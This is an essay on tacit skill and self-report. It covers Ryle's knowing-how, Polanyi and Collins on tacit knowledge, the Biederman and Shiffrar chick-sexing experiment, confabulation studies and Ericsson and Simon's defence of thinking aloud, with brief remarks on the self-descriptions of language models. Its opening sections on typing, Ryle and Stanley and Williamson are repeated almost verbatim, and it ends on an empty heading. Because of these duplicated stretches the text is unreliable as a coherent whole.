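# Capturing the tacit competence of experts and AI models through rules, checklists and self-report

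## What tacit skill is and how to tell whether words have captured it

Tacit competence is skill that its owner can demonstrate but cannot fully put into words. Typing is a familiar example. Psychologists at Vanderbilt and Kobe universities gave 100 people a short typing test, then gave them 80 seconds to fill in the letters on a blank keyboard. They typed an average of 72 words a minute with 94 per cent accuracy, but correctly placed an average of only 15 of the 26 letters (Vanderbilt University, 2013).

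Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don’t know about the QWERTY keyboard*, tested typists with cued recall and recognition as well as the harder test of a blank keyboard, and concluded that their explicit knowledge of the layout is incomplete and inaccurate. Typing does seem to help. In the experiments of *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010), people who first typed two letters judged the direction from one to the other faster, and with smaller errors, than people who only imagined the keyboard.

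Anyone who wants to teach a skill, check it or hand it over to a machine runs into this gap. Experts will nearly always give some description of their skill if asked, but it is hard to tell how much of the skill the description contains.

### Knowing how and knowing that

The standard vocabulary comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. His *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, and denied that knowing how reduces to knowing facts. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all on demand but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or can't apply it.

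A regress argument underlies the example. Suppose that acting intelligently always meant first considering an instruction and then carrying it out. A person can consider an instruction well or badly, since he has to pick the right one at the right moment and see what it requires in the situation. Doing that well would take a further instruction, which would take another, and he would never act. Hertzberg (2023) gives an everyday version in *Acting Automatically*. Someone following assembly instructions must already know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If instructions guided every skill, applying instructions would need instructions too, so a person must be able to do some things without them.

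Ryle's regress argument shows, if it works, that even a perfect description of a skill doesn't supply the ability to use that description. It does not prove that skill is indescribable. Ryle thought it "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. His example was logic, where logicians extract the common pattern from good arguments and teach it to novices as a formula.

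In *Knowing How* (2001), Stanley and Williamson replied that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. They also tried to stop the regress at its first step, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains. They argued that only intentional actions draw on know-how, so a clown who tumbles on purpose uses it but a clumsy man who trips does not. The fact that a light is red can guide a driver to brake without her first deliberately considering it, so she needs no further know-how. Later defenders of Ryle have revised the regress argument to meet this reply, arguing that applying the right fact can be intelligent even when it is unintentional.

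I think the swimming case is a bigger problem for the reply than the regress is. Suppose an instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells you, "That is a way in which you could swim too." If you believe her, you know a fact of the required form, but you still don't know how to swim. Stanley and Williamson's allies answer that you must know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", meaning in a form that can guide your own movements, which you don't get by watching from the poolside. Critics suspect that this reintroduces know-how under another name, and Noë (2005) argues in *Against intellectualism* that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously.

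## What tacit skill is and how to tell whether words have captured it

Tacit competence is skill that its owner can use but cannot fully describe. Typing is an example. Psychologists at Vanderbilt and Kobe universities had 100 people take a short typing test, then gave them 80 seconds to fill in the letters on a blank keyboard. On average, the participants typed 72 words a minute with 94 per cent accuracy but placed only 15 letters correctly on the blank keyboard (Vanderbilt University, 2013).

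Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don’t know about the QWERTY keyboard*, also tested typists with cued recall and recognition, which are easier than a blank keyboard, and concluded that their explicit knowledge of the layout is incomplete and inaccurate. Typing does seem to help. In the experiments of *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010), people who typed two letters before judging the direction from one to the other answered faster and with smaller errors than people who only imagined the keyboard.

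Experts will nearly always describe their skill if asked, but it is hard to tell how much of the skill the description contains. This is a problem for anyone who wants to teach the skill, check it or hand it over to a machine.

### Knowing how and knowing that

The standard vocabulary comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), which separates knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, and denies that knowing how reduces to knowing facts. Ryle imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent learns to recite them all but still plays badly. He doesn't see which maxim fits the position, or he sees it but can't apply it.

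The example rests on a regress argument. Suppose that acting intelligently always meant first considering an instruction and then carrying it out. A person can consider an instruction well or badly, since he has to pick the right one at the right moment and see what it requires in the situation. Doing that well would take a further instruction, which would take another, and he would never get to act. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, gives a more everyday version. Following assembly instructions already takes knowledge of what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If instructions guided every skill, applying instructions would need instructions too, so a person must be able to do some things without them.

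If Ryle's regress argument works, it shows that even a perfect description of a skill does not supply the ability to use that description. It does not prove that skill is indescribable. Ryle thought it "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he pointed to logicians, who extract the common pattern from good arguments and teach it to novices as a formula.

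Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, replied that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. They also tried to stop the regress at its first step, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains. They argued that only intentional actions draw on know-how, so a clown who tumbles on purpose uses it but a clumsy man who trips does not. A driver who brakes at a red light can act on the fact that it is red without deliberately considering that fact, so she needs no further know-how to consider it. Later defenders of Ryle have revised the regress to meet this reply, arguing that applying the right fact can be intelligent even when it is unintentional.

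Swimming causes more trouble for Stanley and Williamson's view. Suppose an instructor points at a swimmer and tells you, truly, that you could swim that way too, and you believe her. You now know a fact of the required form, but you would still drown in deep water. Defenders of the view often answer that you must know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", meaning in a form that can guide your own movements, which watching from the poolside does not supply. Critics suspect that this reintroduces know-how under another name, and *Against intellectualism* (Noë, 2005) argues that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously.

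For someone trying to write a skill down, this dispute matters less than it might seem, because even if an expert's know-how is knowledge of a fact, she holds that fact in a form she can't pass on by telling. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese, whose version of this view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, compares this practical form to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular system can already execute. By the same reasoning, a manual's instructions can be enough for one reader and useless to another, depending on what each can already do.

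### Why people cannot say what they know

"We can know more than we can tell" is the slogan of Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. A cyclist, wrote Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, may have "an entirely wrong or grossly imperfect idea" of how he keeps his balance and ride on merrily. Recognition works the same way. Any description of a friend's face fits a great many strangers, though one could pick the friend out at a glance, and the British police of the time, trying to get faces out of witnesses, worked with a slide file of 550 facial features and still got only one clue among others. (Chick sexing, the sorting of newly hatched chicks into male and female, later became the stock example of such a skill.)

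Polanyi's explanation was based on attention. A batsman relies on his feel for the bat while attending to the ball, and if he looks at the bat he misses. In general, people know the parts of a skill by relying on them to perform the whole, and turning attention to the parts disrupts the performance. Polanyi granted that an observer can use motion studies to identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and that this may help in training. But he thought such studies were always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the fragments must still discover the knack of coordinating them.

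This runs together several reasons for silence, and the sociologist Harry Collins pulled them apart. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what merely has not been said. Someone is keeping a secret, or it doesn't occur to the expert that the learner needs telling.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like balancing on a bicycle.
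- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community's practice. Chicago Reference, summarising Collins's book, gives the example of riding that bicycle through traffic, which depends on how other people behave and expect one to behave.

Collins holds that relational and somatic knowledge can be made explicit in principle, but that collective knowledge cannot, as far as anyone can foresee. His example of the master baker involves a mix of these. Machines can do much of the baking, but judging how much a loaf may vary and still be acceptable depends on collective knowledge. All three kinds feel alike to the person trying to learn them, which makes it hard for an investigator to tell them apart. Someone who says "I can't explain it" may have knowledge that can't be put into words, or may just not have been asked the right question.

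Collins found an example of the relational kind in the 1970s, among British scientists trying to copy a new type of laser. None of them succeeded using written sources alone. Part of the reason was the inductance of a component called the top lead. Scientists who copied existing designs made the lead suitably short without knowing why. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of Collins's book, objects that nobody in this story seems to have known anything about the lead, tacitly or otherwise. The success spread through copying. The objection seems right, and it matters for elicitation because an interviewer cannot learn from an expert what her equipment or habits contribute without her knowledge.

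### Skills that lost their words and skills that never had them

Some experts could once have said what they were doing. In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, Anderson (1982) proposed that a cognitive skill begins in a declarative stage, in which the learner interprets facts about the task, and ends in a procedural stage, in which procedures embody the knowledge directly. Knowledge compilation, the process between these stages, has two parts. Composition collapses a sequence of productions (rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that") into one. Proceduralization builds the needed facts into the productions, so the performer no longer has to retrieve them from memory.

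A learner driver changing gear at first tells herself to press the clutch, move the lever and release the clutch. Hambrick (1998), summarising Anderson, notes that people at this early stage talk themselves through the task, make frequent errors and rely heavily on working memory. After compilation, one rule runs the whole sequence. The intermediate steps no longer pass through her mind separately, so she has little to report. If someone asks how she changes gear, she may well repeat what her instructor told her, but that would describe the method she was taught, which practice may since have altered.

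Typing may not fit the idea that learners start with conscious knowledge and lose it through practice. Snyder and colleagues had skilled typists take a touch-typing tutorial on the Dvorak keyboard, which arranges the letters differently. If the idea were right, they should have known the new layout better than the old one. Instead, the 24 typists placed about 17 letters on a blank Dvorak keyboard, roughly as many as typists place on the ordinary one, and the study found no difference between two hours' exposure and twelve years'. Although the participants were already expert typists and 17 letters is a fair amount to know, the result counts against the idea that a full mental map came first and then faded.

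An investigator studying a compiled skill can look for the original instructions or talk to people who are still learning it, but if the skill was learned by trial and error, there may be no earlier wording to recover. Many skills probably combine instruction with trial and error. The amnesic patient HM, who could not form new memories of facts, improved over ten trials at tracing a star seen only in a mirror. Psychologists took this as evidence that motor skill has its own memory system, but HM could begin each trial only after someone told him again what the task was.

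### Trained networks

A trained neural network raises the same problem. It is a large arithmetical function made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds the products and passes on a transformed sum, until the last layer produces an output. The numbers computed along the way, which change with every input, are called activations. Training sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the network's outputs with examples and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Fine-tuning continues this process on an existing network with a chosen set of examples. The resulting network can be highly competent even though its file contains no statement of that competence. A language model, which is a network trained to produce text, can produce sentences about how it works, but it generates them with the same weights and arithmetic as any other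 text, so a plausible description need not match the actual computation. Collins lists neural nets among the things better described as "mechanism" than as tacit knowledge, but under either name we still have to ask whether a description fits the performance.

### Three routes to a description

One way to capture a skill in words is to ask the performer to describe it. Knowledge elicitation, the organised effort to make an expert's knowledge explicit, has long relied on asking. Hoffman and Lintern (2006), in *Eliciting and Representing the Knowledge of Experts*, trace it back to before Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, which drew on interviews and workplace visits to explain the secrets of the trades. Such self-reports can be wrong, because people sometimes give sincere but false explanations of their own behaviour, which psychologists call confabulation. Even a correct report may not come from the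 skill itself. In *Chord skill*, a study of people who practised pressing several keys at once, 20 of 32 participants could afterwards write down exactly which chords they had practised. But they often worked the chords out on the spot, and those who knew them were no faster than those who didn't.

An observer can also infer rules from the performer's behaviour instead of relying on what the performer says. Polanyi describes an experiment in which certain nonsense syllables preceded an electric shock. Participants came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables but named the wrong ones when questioned. An observer who recorded only their reactions could have worked out the rule. But several rules can fit the same behaviour, and the observer may pick one that the performer does not use and that fails on the next unusual case.

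The remaining method is to look inside the system. In people, this means brain recordings and studies of patients such as HM, which give only a coarse picture. In a neural network, researchers can inspect every weight and activation. These several billion numbers reproduce the competence perfectly but don't explain it, so someone still has to work out a description from them.

### Four tests of a description

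A description can succeed in some respects and fail in others, whichever route it came by. Four tests keep these apart.

- Completeness is the share of the steps, cues and decisions in a skill that the description contains, a cue being any piece of information on which a judgement can rest, such as a symptom or a shape. The difficulty lies in the denominator, since nobody starts with a full list of what the skill contains.
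- Reproduction is how closely a person or system following the description matches the expert's decisions. Raw agreement can flatter. If an inspector rejects 5 parts in 100, the rule "accept everything" agrees with her 95 times and captures none of her skill.
- Transfer is whether a novice or another system performs better once given the description. A fair test needs a similar group that did not get it.
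- Faithfulness is whether a self-report matches what actually drove the behaviour. Checking it takes evidence beyond the report, for instance changing the supposed cause to see whether the behaviour changes.

Polanyi's bicycle serves as an example. He worked out that a rider who tilts by an angle α must steer into a curve, towards the side of the tilt, whose radius r satisfies

r ∝ v² / α

where v is the speed. At twice the speed, the same tilt calls for a curve of four times the radius. As a description of cycling this is far from complete, having nothing in it about pedals, brakes or traffic. On reproduction it may do well for the part it covers: Collins suggests that a robot with fast enough reactions might balance by it, though that is a conjecture and not a trial. It fails on transfer, because no human being can ride by calculating radii. And a cyclist who had read Polanyi and offered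 the formula as her own method would be giving correct physics and, very likely, an unfaithful report.

Catching a ball is an example that doesn't involve a formula. Ball players move their gaze ahead of a ball in flight in quick jumps, but they believe they track it the whole time. "I keep my eye on the ball" is therefore an unfaithful self-report. It may still transfer, meaning that beginners who hear it catch better, but only a trial with beginners could show whether it does.

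## Chick sexing taught with one page of instructions

Two psychologists, Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar, gave beginners a single page of instructions on sexing day-old chicks. After reading it for about a minute, the beginners judged pictures of chicks more accurately than people who had done the job for decades. The beginners never handled a chick, so the trial doesn't show whether they could sex live ones.

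### What sexers do

Egg producers have no use for male chicks, which eat feed and will never lay. The obvious signs of sex, such as the rooster's comb, take about a month to appear. According to Oregon State University, Kiyoshi Masui, Shigeo Hashimoto and Isamu Ono of the Chiba experiment station in Japan found in 1924 that male chicks can be identified sooner by a slight bump at the vent, the opening below the tail.

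A sexer squeezes out the chick's droppings and turns the vent inside out with the thumbs and a forefinger to expose the genital eminence, or "bead", a bump about the size of a pinhead. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, watched a veteran spend roughly half a second looking at each bead. They also interviewed five professionals, who said that at their best they were about 99.4 per cent accurate while sexing some 960 birds an hour. These figures are probably not exaggerated, because hatcheries paid by the bird and therefore kept careful records. However, a sexer could hide a possible mistake by calling a doubtful chick male.

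Sexers cared about the last few per cent of accuracy because of how they were paid. In the 1960s one hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each error, so a sexer would have broken even at 97.2 per cent and owed the hatchery money at 95 per cent. The five professionals estimated that they reached 95 per cent in 2.4 months on average but needed 3.3 years, at about a million birds a year, to reach their best. Several said they spent the extra time learning all the "types", the different forms that the bead and its surroundings can take. One counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard of more than a thousand.

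They had learned on live birds, with experts checking their decisions, and none remembered seeing a simple diagram. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that many sexers say they don't know how they decide. They look at the chick and see a male or a female. He quotes one sexer's recollection of a colleague: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." But the five sexers Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed said they looked for the bead and matched it to types, and some sexers described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

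### The experiment

For almost two decades, Biederman had tried on and off to tell male from female chicks in a published set of 18 pictures. Then a newspaper article led him to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed Carlson while he worked through several hundred birds, and asked him to circle the critical area on each picture. Once he had shown them where to look, they could see the difference and put it into words themselves. The male bead was convex, and the female bead was flat or concave. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

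They thought this contrast was especially easy to use because a convex outline looks convex from almost any angle. Length and degree of curvature change with the angle, and people judge them slowly and inaccurately.

The instruction sheet directed readers to find two large cylindrical lobes near the bottom of the picture, then look between their ends or slightly above. It described male beads as round and full, like a ball or a watermelon, and female beads as either flattish or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. It also included sketches of each shape and noted that male beads are usually, but not always, larger.

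The novices were 36 students and faculty members at two universities. They judged all 18 pictures, knowing that half were male, and got no feedback. The Santa Cruz group then read the sheet and judged the pictures again in a new order, while the Buffalo group judged them again without reading it.

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt | Weighted by how common each type is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices given the sheet | 60.5% | 84% | 65.3% before, 89.8% after |
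| Novices not given the sheet | 59.0% | 54.1% | not reported |
| Five professionals | 72% | no second attempt | 84.1% |

Biederman and Shiffrar also compared which pictures each group got wrong. They calculated each group's average accuracy on each of the 18 pictures, then correlated the groups' scores. The correlation between novices and professionals was .21 before instruction and .82 afterwards. Squaring these figures shows that the novices' scores predicted 4 per cent of the variation in the professionals' scores before instruction and 67 per cent afterwards. The novices' scores after instruction correlated more strongly with the professionals' scores than with their own scores before instruction, where the correlation was .63.

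The novices shared the professionals' mistakes, probably because both groups were judging the pictures by much the same features. All five professionals mistook one female chick for a male. Its bead pointed towards the camera, so the bead's concave outline could look convex, and anyone judging by outline would be likely to make the same mistake.

### How far the result goes

The novices did not become better sexers than the professionals. T. H. Canfield, who published the pictures in 1941, had chosen them to illustrate rare and difficult types. Biederman and Shiffrar corrected for this using Canfield's count of how often each type turned up among 10,000 chicks, but the professionals still scored only 84.1 per cent, far below their accuracy at work.

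When judging pictures, the professionals never missed the two most common types of either sex, which make up about three-fifths of chicks. Their weighted score therefore implies that they got only about 60 per cent of the remaining two-fifths right. A sexer who is 99.4 per cent accurate on live birds must get at least 98 per cent of those same types right, so the pictures lacked something the professionals rely on. Biederman and Shiffrar guess that it was movement, because a sexer who is unsure about a live chick can vary the pressure and watch the bead expand and contract.

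The test also favoured the rule. Biederman and Shiffrar tested the contrast on the same 18 pictures they had used to work it out, so the novices never had to apply it to any other pictures. The comparison group came from another university rather than being randomly assigned. The paper describes two groups of 18 but reports results for only 16 uninstructed novices. These flaws are very unlikely to have produced a gain of more than 23 points, but the gain on new pictures is unknown.

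How much the instructions would help with live chicks is also unknown. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their novices could match professionals on the job, because the work also takes skilled hands. The closest thing to a test on live chicks comes from the 1930s, when the method reached North America. *Chick Sexing Is Becoming Popular* describes a course in which students studied wax models of the eminence and then typically sexed 75 to 80 per cent of their first 100 live chicks correctly. A good student could expect to reach 90 per cent after about 5,000 chicks. *Learning to Sex Chicks* (Forsyth, 1934) describes a four-day class of about fifteen hatcherymen, in which six reached 90 to 95 per cent and the rest at least 80.

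These reports make it plausible that a beginner can quickly reach about 80 per cent accuracy, although they come from people promoting the method and nobody taught a comparison group without instructions. Beeson (1934), in *Chick Sexing*, reached that level after two weeks of intermittent practice, and explained that about 80 chicks in 100 are of relatively easy types. At the rates the hatchery paid in the 1960s, that accuracy would have lost him money on every tray.

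### What had gone unsaid

The cue was not a secret. Masui and his colleagues had described a bump in 1924, and working sexers used the words "round" and "pointy". Shape helps because the presence of a bump doesn't settle the sex. Beeson notes that about 40 per cent of females still have a perceptible one at hatching. The uninstructed novices seem to have treated any prominent bump as male, which got them slightly above chance but misled them when a male's bump was small or a female's was large.

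Biederman had lacked the location for all those years. Carlson could mark it with a pencil as soon as someone asked, so it was relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, meaning that the expert could have shared it but had no occasion to. Structured interviews with experts depend on finding questions that bring out this kind of knowledge.

The rare types are harder to teach with one page of instructions. Biederman and Shiffrar suspected that when the usual contour isn't apparent, sexers match the bird to a remembered type and use features that matter only for that type. A single rule can't cover such cases, but pictures might, so they suggested an album of rare types with the critical features marked. At least two other illustrated guides existed, though they believed that Canfield's pictures were the only ones of their kind. Beeson had learned from an illustrated textbook, *Sexing Baby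 Chicks*, that set out six male types and four female ones, and *Sexing day-old Chicks* (1934), a notice of another handbook, lists 16 pages of photographs. Two early students told Beeson that classifying the formations without the textbook would have been extremely difficult. He agreed, but insisted that nobody could learn from the book alone.

His reason was largely the difficulty of the handling. If the beginner opens the vent too little, the eminence stays hidden, and if he opens it too far, the intestine slides out and covers everything. Forsyth thought that no amount of practice at this was too much for a beginner. Beeson quotes a Japanese maxim, "learn to see with your fingers". The instruction sheet doesn't cover handling, because a photograph shows a vent that somebody else has already opened.

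The sheet reproduces the professionals' judgements of pictures well and novices learn to use it quickly, but it is far from a complete description of the whole skill. The experiment also suggests that the sexers' own descriptions are more accurate than their reputation would suggest, since "round" and "pointy" fit the pattern of errors. "I just see it" may fairly describe how the decision feels, but it doesn't identify the cues that produce that feeling.

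### Whether the skill is unusual

Horsey thinks "just seeing" the answer is not psychologically special, since everyone recognises chairs and tigers quickly and accurately without being able to say how. He is puzzled that people learn to recognise tigers without lessons, while farmers kept poultry for millennia without learning to sex a chick.

His answer is that people pick up cues automatically, but only from features they attend to. He cites experiments on unconscious learning that suggest this. Built-in tendencies direct people's attention to the useful parts of faces and animals, but not to a chick's bead, so a teacher has to point it out.

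He also denies that experts take in the chick as an indivisible whole, and supports this with an analogy to reading. Skilled readers feel that they recognise whole words at a glance, but when Van Orden asked people "Is it a flower?" and showed them the word "rows", they often said yes, which suggests that they were turning the letters into sounds without noticing. This shows that a judgement can feel whole and still depend on separate cues. Van Orden's experiment didn't test chick sexers, though, and the shared errors in Biederman and Shiffrar's experiment are better evidence that sexers' judgements depend on separate cues.

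Horsey holds that a cue learned from a book stays conscious, so an expert's fast judgements must use cues she learned unconsciously after the lesson had directed her attention to the right place. If he is right, the instruction sheet gets a novice started but doesn't describe what Carlson did. Anderson's account of knowledge compilation allows another possibility, that the stated rule itself becomes automatic with practice. Biederman and Shiffrar's novices stopped after 18 pictures, which was too little practice to show which account is right.

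### Being told and being shown

The process Horsey describes is perceptual learning, which *Adaptively triggered comparisons enhance perceptual category learning* defines as experience-driven improvement in picking up information. Nobody appears to have repeated the chick experiment or compared the sheet with an equal amount of practice on labelled pictures. Studies of other materials give some idea of what to expect.

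*Category learning difficulties in ADHD across modalities and multiple learning systems* summarises an influential theory that people have two systems for learning categories. An explicit system tests hypotheses and works best when a verbal rule separates the categories, while an implicit system learns from reinforcement and works best when no easily stated rule separates them. The explicit system seems suited to learning the common types of chick, but it may not be suited to some of the rare ones.

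When a simple rule exists, telling people the rule can replace carefully ordered practice. Learners often do better if they start with easy examples before hard ones. *Benefits of fading in perceptual learning* reports that this advantage disappeared when Pashler and Mozer told people beforehand which dimension mattered. Apparently, the easy examples had been helping people find out what to look at.

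Showing learners where to look also works better than giving them examples alone. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (2018), online workers were randomly assigned to different methods of learning to classify images. Some saw only the correct label after each answer, while others also saw a visual explanation laid over the image. When the images were chosen at random for both groups, those who saw explanations did better on the later test in every dataset.

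The closest parallel to the chick study involves faces. Towler and colleagues asked professional facial examiners to rate the similarity of 11 features in pairs of photographs. The examiners' ratings of ears and of marks such as scars and moles best predicted whether the two faces belonged to one person. Novices undervalued these features. *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training* reports that a course teaching novices to compare them raised accuracy by 6 per cent, almost half of the professionals' advantage. The investigators took the cues from the experts' ratings, so they did not need the experts to know which ones mattered.

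Other attempts have had mixed results. In *Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners*, novices who took a module lasting five and a half minutes improved at comparing fingerprints relative to an untrained group, but similar training did not improve their comparison of faces. In *Feature-by-feature comparison and holistic processing in unfamiliar face matching*, 20 people instructed to compare faces feature by feature showed no significant gain. A short instruction probably works best when one feature settles most cases, as the bead's outline does in chicks. An ear or a mole changes the probability that two photographs show the same person, but the examiner still has to weigh it against the rest of the face.

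## People explaining their own choices and skills

The words "round" and "pointy" that chick sexers used fitted the mistakes they made, so the words had some connection with their judgements. But people can explain themselves just as readily while leaving out something that demonstrably influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected such cases in *Telling More Than We Can Know* and argued that people have little or no direct awareness of how they reach a judgement.

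### Stockings and washing powder

Interviewers in a shop, pretending to run a consumer survey, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when giving their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly.

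Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments. They guessed that people look along a row from left to right and wait to choose until they have seen the later items.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then did a word-association task. Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the pair doubled the average frequency of target words like "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

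Some of these reasons may have been correct, since about half of the students who gave a target word would have given it anyway, and nobody can tell which ones. Their answers to a direct question were more telling. When the experimenters asked whether the word pairs had had an effect, about a third of the students said yes, but these reports did not match the pairs' estimated effect on each word. For some words nobody reported an influence, while for one word the number who did was 244 per cent of the estimated number actually influenced.

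### Shared theories of causes

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who explain a response don't consult a memory of how it came about. They judge what would plausibly cause a response like that, using theories that they mostly share with everyone around them. Someone who enjoyed a party says he liked the people there. On this view, he has asked himself why people enjoy parties in general, then made a quick check that his six worst enemies were absent. His answer may be true, but if it is false he is confabulating. (Researchers have since claimed the same pattern for language models.)

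If this is right, an outsider who knows only the bare facts of the situation should give the same explanation as the person who was in it. If people instead have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an observer of their inputs and outputs lacks, their explanations should be more accurate than the outsider's.

Nisbett and his colleague Nancy Bellows tested this with a woman's long application file for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. They varied five factors between readers: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, as academically outstanding, as having spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk and as having been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated her on four qualities and then estimated how much each factor had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file answered questions such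 as how much a person's attractiveness would influence their liking for her.

The experimenters measured the real effect of a detail, such as the coffee, by comparing the average ratings of readers whose file mentioned it with those of readers whose file did not. They then correlated the reported effects with the observers' guesses and with the real effects.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
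|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Sympathy for clients | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |

The readers were right about intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of .98. Everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence, so nobody needs introspection to say so. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer who has a general description of the case. This demanding standard is useful for testing faithfulness because it separates what people know about themselves from what anybody could have guessed.

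The correlations are weak evidence because each is based on only five facts. With so few, a correlation of .14 is statistically compatible with true values from about −.85 to .91. The comparison is also a little unfair to the readers. Each reader saw one version of the file and reported how the coffee had affected her own opinion, while the "real effect" was an average difference between groups.

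The following year, the psychologists Smith and Miller criticised the paper for never defining the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and for using inappropriate statistical tests in several of its studies. When they reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows experiment, they found clear evidence that people did have some access to their own mental processes. They recommended that researchers study when people have this access rather than whether they have it.

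### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues got people to give reasons for choices they had not made. An experimenter showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. The participant pointed to the more attractive face, and the experimenter handed over that photograph and sometimes asked for an explanation. On three trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

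Participants noticed only 13 per cent of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even counting those they claimed afterwards to have noticed. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked wore none. Hall, Johansson and colleagues named this effect choice blindness. They later repeated the trick in a supermarket with jam and tea, where shoppers missed about two-thirds of the swaps.

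The man can't have chosen the face for its earrings, because they were on the one he rejected. The experimenters found little difference in detail, emotion or confidence between explanations given after a swap and those given without one, so an interviewer who had only the transcripts could not have picked out the confabulations. This doesn't show that people also invent their reasons when nobody swaps the photographs. Some participants may have been describing what they liked about the photograph in front of them, which is a natural way to answer the question. Their replies would then be poor evidence about the original choice, whether or not the photographs had been swapped.

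### Thinking aloud

The best-known defence of self-report is Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They complained that critics lumped very different kinds of report together as "introspection". They modelled how people produce reports and used the model to predict which reports would be accurate.

In the model, whatever a person is attending to is in short-term memory, which holds only a few familiar items at once. She can report these items directly. Some also enter long-term memory, where she may be able to find them later. She can't report anything that was never in short-term memory, though she can still guess.

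Suppose someone multiplies 17 by 45 in her head. She may work out that 7 times 45 is 315, add 450 and get 765. If she talks as she goes, she can mention each of these numbers because she has to hold them in mind to continue. She can't say how she knew that 7 times 5 is 35, because that answer came out of long-term memory in one step. With practice, there are more things she can't report, much as in Anderson's account of knowledge compilation.

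Ericsson and Simon put the most trust in thinking aloud, where people say whatever they are attending to while they do a task. Finding words for a mental image may slow people down slightly, but Ericsson and Simon's model predicts that it won't change the course of their thinking. They rank recall straight after a short task second, as long as the question is about that one occasion. They distrust general questions after a long series of trials, such as "How did you do these tasks?", because people may answer from what they know about how the tasks should be done. They also distrust requests for motives and causes, and questions about what someone would have done in other circumstances, because these force people to infer. Asking for explanations during a task can also change how people do it.

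The wording of the question also matters. If an experimenter asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?", the person could say yes without remembering anything. If she mentions X without being prompted, that is much better evidence that she used it.

In this reply, Ericsson and Simon agree that people in the 1977 studies were often inferring, and say that participants were asked for information they had never attended to. Nisbett and Wilson had accepted that their studies didn't rule out accurate reports, for instance from people interrupted in the middle of a process. The two sides differ most over cases where the cause was in plain view.

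In a 1931 experiment, Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. Most people didn't think of hanging a weight on one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. After a few minutes Maier casually set a cord moving, and people then typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning.

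Ericsson and Simon point out, as other writers had not, that the people who failed to mention the hint described the solution as arriving in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step did mention it. The hint may have passed through the first group's attention too briefly to leave anything to report. This explains why they didn't mention it, but it doesn't explain another of Maier's results. He showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one, and all of them credited the useless hint and denied that the useful one had helped. People would give that answer if they were relying on a theory about what ought to have helped, but not if they had only forgotten the useful hint.

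Even a sincere report of what a person was attending to can leave things out. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment in which people learned a concept, wrote down their rule for it and sorted a set of test items. A week later, the writers sorted the items again using only their written rules, and strangers sorted them using the same rules. The writers' new sorts matched the strangers' sorts better than they matched the writers' original sorts. The writers had evidently known something at first that they didn't write down, but it can't have been much, because all the sorts agreed closely. The test measures how well a written rule reproduces a skill, without requiring a list of everything the skill contains.

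### What counts as a fair question

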